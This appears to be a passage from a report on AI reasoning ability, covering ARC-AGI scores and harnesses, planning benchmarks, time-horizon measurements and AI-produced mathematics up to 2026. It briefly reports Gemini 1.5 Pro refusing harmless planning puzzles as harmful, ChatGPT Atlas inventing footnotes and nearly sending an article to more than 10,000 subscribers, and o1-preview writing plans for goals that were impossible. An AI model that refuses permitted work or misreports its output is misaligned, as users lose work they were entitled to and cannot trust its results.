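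Program search can work even without neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a purely symbolic system that searches for the program that best combines brevity and accuracy. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winner's network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, higher than either alone.

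The 2026 contest then produced the result that is hardest to explain by leaked answers. Contest entries run without internet access on puzzles that stay private, so no AI company sees them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. The best score a year earlier was 24.03%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from Chen's team, says that the winning system used open-source AI.

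Neural networks can now infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, at least when the rule is about coloured grids. But success on ARC means less than it once seemed to. A network with 7 million parameters can solve grid puzzles and do nothing else, so a good score is weak evidence of *general* intelligence unless the same system also does well on other tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives the player no examples. Its small turn-based games have no stated rules or goal, so the player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels of a game build on earlier ones. Performance depends on both how many levels a player completes and how few actions it needs, because each action provides experience and, under Chollet's definition, learning from less experience counts for more.

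People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, although models had by then effectively saturated both earlier tests. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April, gives a best score of 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At first, newer models also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported such scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, after the foundation studied 160 games they had played.

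The scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could do research mathematics. Later that month, the foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new flagship, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that manages a model's memory and passes it each new state of the game. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model writes notes and carries forward only what it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at several levels of reasoning effort,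 including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also corrected a comparison that TNW and many other outlets had printed, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

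That is still a very large improvement, and the harness can't account for all of the 99.9% either. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving Sol much the same help by retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, far below what Astra scored with the adapter. The adapter also contains no information about the games. It lets a model keep its train of thought, which people playing the games could do as well. Whether such software counts as part of a deep learning method is a separate question. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

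Models have continued to improve under both harnesses. According to Faisal, in the foundation's results of 4 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

### What explains the scores?

Expensive search no longer explains how models score well on ARC-AGI-1. In 2024, it was reasonable to describe o3 as relying on such search, with scores that depended on spending. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, trying everything would take many actions, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected efficient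 use of actions to remain a dividing line between people and AI.

Astra is still expensive. Its cheapest run cost $17,332. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed, so the same money would have paid for nearly a thousand successful human games. Comparing the number of actions also favors the model somewhat, because a person can press a key in a moment and has little reason to deliberate first, while Astra can do a great deal of computation before each move. By the foundation's measure, Astra learns from less experience than people do, but that measure doesn't count this computation.

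The notes and programs Astra wrote are a better argument for real abstraction. In its notes, it invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for objects, the coordinates of the controls, and the order of planned moves. In a separate test, the foundation let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Both Chollet's critics and his supporters would have said that a system is working out a rule when it predicts the next state of an unfamiliar game and corrects its model if the prediction fails. Code seems to help small models too. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, where entries also run offline, ARC Prize (2026) gave the June milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs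 later won the contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

Practice on the format is harder to rule out. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that they correctly translated the digits into ARC's colours without being given the code, so they must have seen ARC data in training. The test puzzles were hidden, so this does not mean that the models had memorised the answers, but hidden puzzles use the same ideas as the public ones. Vakde says that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set also appears in its training set. A model trained on 100,000 similar puzzles is in much the same position as Lake and Baroni's network, which could infer a new grammar after training on 100,000 others.

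Practice on each new format seems to matter. o3 did very well on ARC-AGI-1 and then got 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Models that had mastered both got less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Each time, scores recovered after developers had worked on the new format for some months, while the people the foundation recruited could solve the tasks on their first visit. A defender of the models could answer that each test was designed to be hard for the models of its day, so a low first score was guaranteed, and that models are catching up faster each time. They took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3.

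Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, so practice counts against a system even if it never sees the test puzzles. The leaderboards record the cost of each answer and, for the games, the number of actions, but not the trillions of words and unknown number of practice puzzles the models were trained on. The scores are good evidence that models can now work out new rules of these kinds, but much weaker evidence that they have become intelligent in Chollet's sense.

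### Chollet's current view

Chollet still thinks that making models larger is not the way to general intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he argued in 2025 that the era of scaling was over and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems, much as a programmer does. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". GPT-4.5, the largest model of the older kind that OpenAI had released, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, which supports his view.

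He was right to doubt pure scaling, but in 2024 he also doubted systems built on language models, and those systems now lead all three tests. The successful models adapt while they answer, which he had said was necessary, but they are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

The foundation's September page on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is the nearest thing to his verdict on the latest models. The foundation calls Astra a step change there, and its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. But the foundation does not call Astra an AGI, a term it reserves for systems that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of life. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and, according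 to Faisal, will require new ideas instead of applying known ones. Existing models' scores on its first day should be better evidence of how they handle the unfamiliar than the scores their successors reach after a year of preparation.

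## Can they plan, and carry a long task through?

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player has to discover the rules before it can plan, whereas standard planning problems supply them. The planner gets a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with the conditions each one requires, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Conventional planning programs search systematically through the possible states, and a simple program can check whether a plan works.

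Researchers can also change how such a problem looks without changing its logic, which makes it a good test of whether networks only appear to plan, as Cremer's pessimists suspect.

### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built the best-known test of this kind, PlanBench. Most published results come from its Blocksworld problems, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, then the red one, and then put the orange block on the red one. The plan works, but the red block did not need to move.

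GPT-4 found a working plan for 34.3% of 600 such problems, none with more than five blocks. InstructGPT-3, an earlier model, did so for 6.8%. On the version that requires an optimal plan, GPT-4 scored 33%, compared with a preliminary human baseline of 70% in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). When GPT-4 was given a list of actions and had to describe the resulting arrangement, which should be easier than planning, it was correct only 31.8% of the time. Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), since updated with 2026 models, the three strongest models predicted the results of action sequences in a small grid world with over 90% accuracy.

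The group then disguised the problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, the actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" (*AlgoPilot*, 2026), so a model has to work out what they do from their stated conditions and effects. The new names make no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the disguised problems when the prompt included a solved example, and one problem in 600 when it didn't. It solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, on the grounds that the request was harmful.

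Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, concluded that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, a model rebuilds, word by word, something like the plans in its training text, and does badly when unfamiliar names make those plans hard to retrieve. He thought many claims about planning confused knowing what plans usually contain with producing one that somebody could carry out. A wedding plan, for example, can look sensible even if two of its steps conflict. His group's *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) recommends that the model propose plans and an external program check them.

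The disguise is a clever control, but failing the disguised problems doesn't prove that a system cannot reason, because people also rely on familiar content. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards to turn over to check a rule. Nearly three quarters chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age, and none did when it was about letters and numbers. Still, a person with a pencil and plenty of time would presumably solve more than 4% of the disguised block problems.

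*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, within a week of its release. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It solved 52.8% of the disguised problems and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, where earlier models had scored zero. But on larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6% even with ordinary names. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan anyway in 54%.

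The group responded by calling o1 an approximate reasoner instead of an approximate retriever, a substantial concession. It also noted that running 100 problems on o1-preview cost $42.12, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved them all on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### Against the competition planners

Five blocks are too few to test current models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed over 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and the planners they were compared with had 30 minutes per problem. A program checked every plan.

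| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore lost only 14 of 245 problems to the disguise that had defeated GPT-4. A retrieval theorist could attribute this to the model recognising the puzzles, but recognition explains little of the score. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified a familiar domain from its structure alone, such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, even though every name was random. But it did this in only four of the eight domains, and in the other four it lost seven problems in total. Working out which known problem an unfamiliar description matches is also a fairly good use of knowledge.

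*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on block problems whose actions have been renamed. The model typically needs 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve one. As it reasons, its internal representations of the actions gradually come to reflect what the actions do more than their names, which is hard to describe as retrieval.

The other recent results are less clear. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without help, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% on Mystery Blocksworld and GPT-5.4 scored 33%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when it only had to translate the problem into formal language for a conventional planner. The settings may partly explain its low unaided score, because the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% over four PlanBench domains on which GPT-5.4 averaged 28%. A language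 model graded each answer against a reference plan and may have rejected some valid alternatives.

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) gives the most pessimistic recent account. In PlanBench-style tests run between June and September 2026, an average of only 3.55 actions per plan could be executed, while the best plans had 9.47. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action broke the rules. However, these averages include small open models and leave out about a third of the attempts, which produced no usable plan. In the satellite domain, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 39%. Success there ranged from 3% to 57% depending on the type of prompt, so how the problems were posed probably accounts for a good part of the failure.

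It was fair to say in 2023 that language models cannot plan, but it is wrong about the best reasoning models of 2026. Their planning still takes a lot of computation and comes without guarantees. Corrêa and colleagues asked for any valid plan, and conventional planners keep a clear advantage when the plan has to be the shortest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse than the conventional planners in some domains. It solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while they solved 28 to 34.

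### Do small errors add up?

A more general argument concerns length. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the result, then

chance of completing n steps = (1 − e)^n

Yann LeCun used this formula in talks in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time were doomed, because their answers drift away from the correct ones exponentially with length. The second row of this table shows what happens if the system notices and repairs 99% of its errors:

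| Uncorrected errors per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether errors are fatal. A wrong token usually isn't fatal, because a model can write "wait, that's wrong" and start again, as reasoning models often do.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues gave a more careful version in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They broke tasks such as multiplication into graphs of small operations and found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Models did better when the training data contained similar pieces of the calculation, which suggested that they were matching fragments and had not learned the procedure. Their theorem allows for recovery. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track at each step with probability c. Over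 many steps, the chance that it is on track then approaches

c / (c + e)

Dziri and colleagues assumed that c, the chance of recovering from an error at each step, is very small, because a wrong number in the middle of a multiplication seldom leads to the right answer by luck. The model then almost always ends up wrong. But if e, the chance of making an error at each step, is 1% and c is 9%, the model is on track 90% of the time, however long the task is. Whether errors accumulate depends on how often a system can detect them, which varies widely between tasks.

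In Corrêa and colleagues' study, GPT-5 produced a correct 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. If each step had carried a 1% risk of a fatal error, the chance of getting the whole plan right would have been about 1 in 35 million. An even chance of success requires an uncorrected error rate of about 0.04% per step. Elevator plans are repetitive, and this was the longest success among many attempts, so GPT-5 is not that reliable in general. But LeCun's formula, with an error rate as high as 1% per step, cannot hold for every task.

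### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, including some of the team behind the kiwi problem, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

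Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Both failed on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, accuracy was about zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

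Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, the answer would run to more than 160,000 tokens, and Apple had limited the models to 64,000. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one that worked.

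Lawsen wrote the reply partly as a joke and later acknowledged mistakes in it, but these objections are correct. They don't explain every failure, though, because the models also failed when the solution was a list of 1,023 moves, which fits easily within 64,000 tokens.

The compounding formula explains the sudden collapse more simply than a loss of reasoning does. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves. With an uncorrected error rate of 0.5% per move, a model would succeed 86% of the time with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. A small, constant error rate therefore produces a sharp drop in accuracy as disks are added. This doesn't account for the shrinking chains of thought, but it fits the main result and suggests that the models failed to execute a long routine accurately.

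In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested whether better error correction would be enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it for one move at a time, giving it the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. The system repeated each request until one answer led by a set number of votes, and it discarded badly formatted or overlong replies as signs of faulty reasoning.

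If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, taking one vote per move gives practically no chance of finishing all million moves. Requiring an answer to lead by four votes lowers the error rate to about 1 in 100 million per move and raises the chance of finishing to about 99%. The total number of votes grows only moderately, because most moves are settled after a few votes.

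This shows that a system built from unreliable language models can finish a very long task. It doesn't show that the model can plan, since the researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the work. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide, because the best next move follows from the position and a fixed rule, whereas a lawyer drafting a contract has to keep the whole document in mind. Voting helps only when mistakes are more or less random. If a model misinterprets the assignment, all its copies are likely to misinterpret it in the same way.

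### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task models can complete. It has people skilled in the relevant field do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records or estimates how long each one takes them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

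Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and e is the mathematical constant, not an error rate. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task in ten minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the 50% time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on a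 handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Toby Ord proposed a way to connect these measurements with the compounding argument. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate would then halve with every additional stretch of length h:

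chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Ord's formula predicts that a model will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for that model. The formula therefore predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure for the 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

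The estimates are rough, since METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But even at the bottom of that range, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and METR's curve shows it doing better on long ones. For tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, a curve through METR's two figures gives about 31% success, while Ord's formula gives 6%.

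Differences between tasks would explain this pattern. If a model always succeeded at half of all tasks and always failed at the other half, whatever their length, its success rate would be 50% for both five-minute and five-day tasks, and errors would not be accumulating. Real models are somewhere between this case and Ord's formula. Longer tasks are harder for them, but they also fail some short tasks for other reasons. This should encourage optimists about very long tasks, but it also means that models are less reliable on short ones. An employer who needs a job done properly four times out of five can give a model known for five-hour tasks only jobs of up to 27 minutes.

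### Work that nobody can check quickly

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, which a single figure doesn't show. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. Redwood estimated that by March 2026 the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years of human work, roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks.

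The model works by repairing errors on a large scale. It first writes a set of tests, then changes its program, runs the tests, and fixes whatever fails. It can recover from many bad decisions because the tests reveal most of them and it can keep going for as long as someone pays for the computation. In two trials on projects that Redwood thought would take people 3 to 30 years, models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the models needed reminders to keep going. Redwood did not identify the projects, so outsiders can't check these estimates. Redwood also estimated the 90% horizon at hours or days, much lower than the 50% horizon.

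Redwood thought the horizon was two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's tasks. It blamed poor judgment, meaning that models choose unpromising approaches or rate a result as good when it isn't. According to Redwood, judgment is improving much more slowly than the ability to work through a task.

Redwood distinguishes tasks a model can check for itself while working, tasks only its developers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Reinforcement learning works on the first two groups, since developers can score the attempts. If training were the main reason models do well at software, performance should fall most between the second group and the third. Redwood thinks it falls more between the first and the second. If so, models depend heavily on catching their own mistakes while they work, as the formula with c and e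 suggests.

Professional work often offers no such check. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, was meant to test models on this kind of work. Experts from 44 occupations wrote realistic assignments, and other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals shortly after the test came out, but the effect on the economy remained small. GDPval's assignments are self-contained, so the model does not have to find out what the client wants or which file on a shared drive is current.

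The Epoch article therefore describes trials of three tasks from its author's job. Claude Code had to rebuild a web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The page worked, but its predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data he provided, but it left out some of the survey questions and gave unsupported explanations. After about forty comments in two rounds, he still thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs into two publishing systems, about two hours of tedious work. Claude had trouble with copy and paste. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas transferred the text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

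One person's half-hour or hour with each task is weak evidence, and these models have since been replaced. The article puts the date by which AI has an even chance of doing each task on the first try between late 2027 and early 2029. The failure at copying a document does fit METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That would reduce five hours to between three and eight minutes. These shorter horizons were doubling about twice a year, roughly the same rate as the main ones. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so at that rate visual computer use is about three years behind software.

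Larger tests of professional work have produced similar results. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, published *APEX-Agents* in January 2026. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and require searching a project's files and using several applications. The best model completed 24% of them on its first attempt. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports nearly the same rate for a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, based on assignments from working professionals. Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's main authors, said his team built it to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

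A completion rate of one in four is far from that prediction. It also understates how useful the models are, because a professional can often correct nearly finished work faster than they could do all of it themselves. But somebody has to read the work closely enough to find the mistakes, which can take hours for a contract or a financial model.

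## Can they produce new mathematics?

A computer can check a mathematical proof without an expert's help once somebody has written it in a formal language, so mathematics is a good place to look for real discoveries by neural networks. Many people doubted that networks would make any. Models learn from proofs that people have already written. According to the retrieval view that Chollet and Kambhampati defended in 2024, a model can combine pieces of those proofs but can't find an argument that depends on a new idea.

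In an August 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would have noticed a few cures by now. Amodei replied, in effect, that the models were not yet skilled enough.

The argument assumes that anyone who knows two related facts will notice the relation. But a million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all worthless, and a model considers none of them until someone prompts it. Branwen's *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) suggested having models examine random pairs of ideas in the background and keep the few that looked promising. On this account, models had not made the discoveries because nobody had paid to run the search.

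Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that a breakthrough requires asking a question nobody else has thought of. He compared language models to excellent students, who answer other people's questions well.

### Contest problems

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school contests, and the best model they tested got 6.9% right. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 got about 95% of a 500-problem sample right. A program marks these tests by comparing final answers, so a correct guess gets the same credit as a proof.

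Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean, a programming language for proofs, and some solutions took the systems up to three days. Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, then marked the solutions by the competition's rules. DeepMind's paper on the result appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

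A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, the gold threshold, by reading the problems in English and writing ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's answers. OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own, which is a weaker check. Both models solved five problems and failed the same one, which was to cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, AI systems now get full marks in international contests, whereas in 2023 ChatGPT earned barely a fifth of the points in a secondary-school olympiad.

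Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder than earlier benchmarks. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems and kept them unpublished, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest part, consists of research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the one problem that still had not been solved by any AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

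The two percentages come from different problem sets. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after a review that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers marked wrong may therefore have been right answers to faulty questions, though this could hardly explain most of the rise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems. Even a perfect score would not show that models can produce new mathematics, because somebody already knew every answer.

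### Unsolved problems

Patel's premise was already doubtful by the end of 2023. That December, DeepMind reported that FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs and another program scores them, had improved a record in the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch raised the record from 496 points to 512. In 2025, DeepMind tried a successor, AlphaEvolve, on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These results are new, but they come from a special kind of problem, in which a short program can check whether one construction is better than another.

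Novelty is hard to judge. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. The same month, two mathematicians resolved Erdős's problem 707 and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof, then learned that a counterexample had been published in 1947.

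By mid-2026, models were solving problems that many people had tried. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to about the middle of May. Famous successes are little help in judging how often a model succeeds unless the number of attempts is also known. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), Epoch AI reported solutions to 2 of 68 open Erdős problems in a run with a fixed budget.

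OpenAI made a far larger attempt, releasing results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. About 234 full solutions would be just under 6% of the problems tried.

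The rates can't be compared directly, since the problems, models and budgets differed. A 6% success rate isn't poor, because professional mathematicians fail at most of the famous problems they try. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The solved problems weren't all neglected ones, since e15 reports that the release settled 16 problems on which Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, had worked for years.

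It is less certain how much of the release is correct. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. They consider this normal for frontier mathematics. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to tell how much help the model received.

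### What a Lean proof establishes

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what people intended. For example, Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines 1/0 as 0, so a careless formal version of a hard problem can be easy for reasons unrelated to the original problem.

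The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a written paper and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two proofs.

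*Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (Hindustan Times) says OpenAI's result addresses a "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, so the force would not disqualify the result. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) mentions another claimed solution, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted in November.

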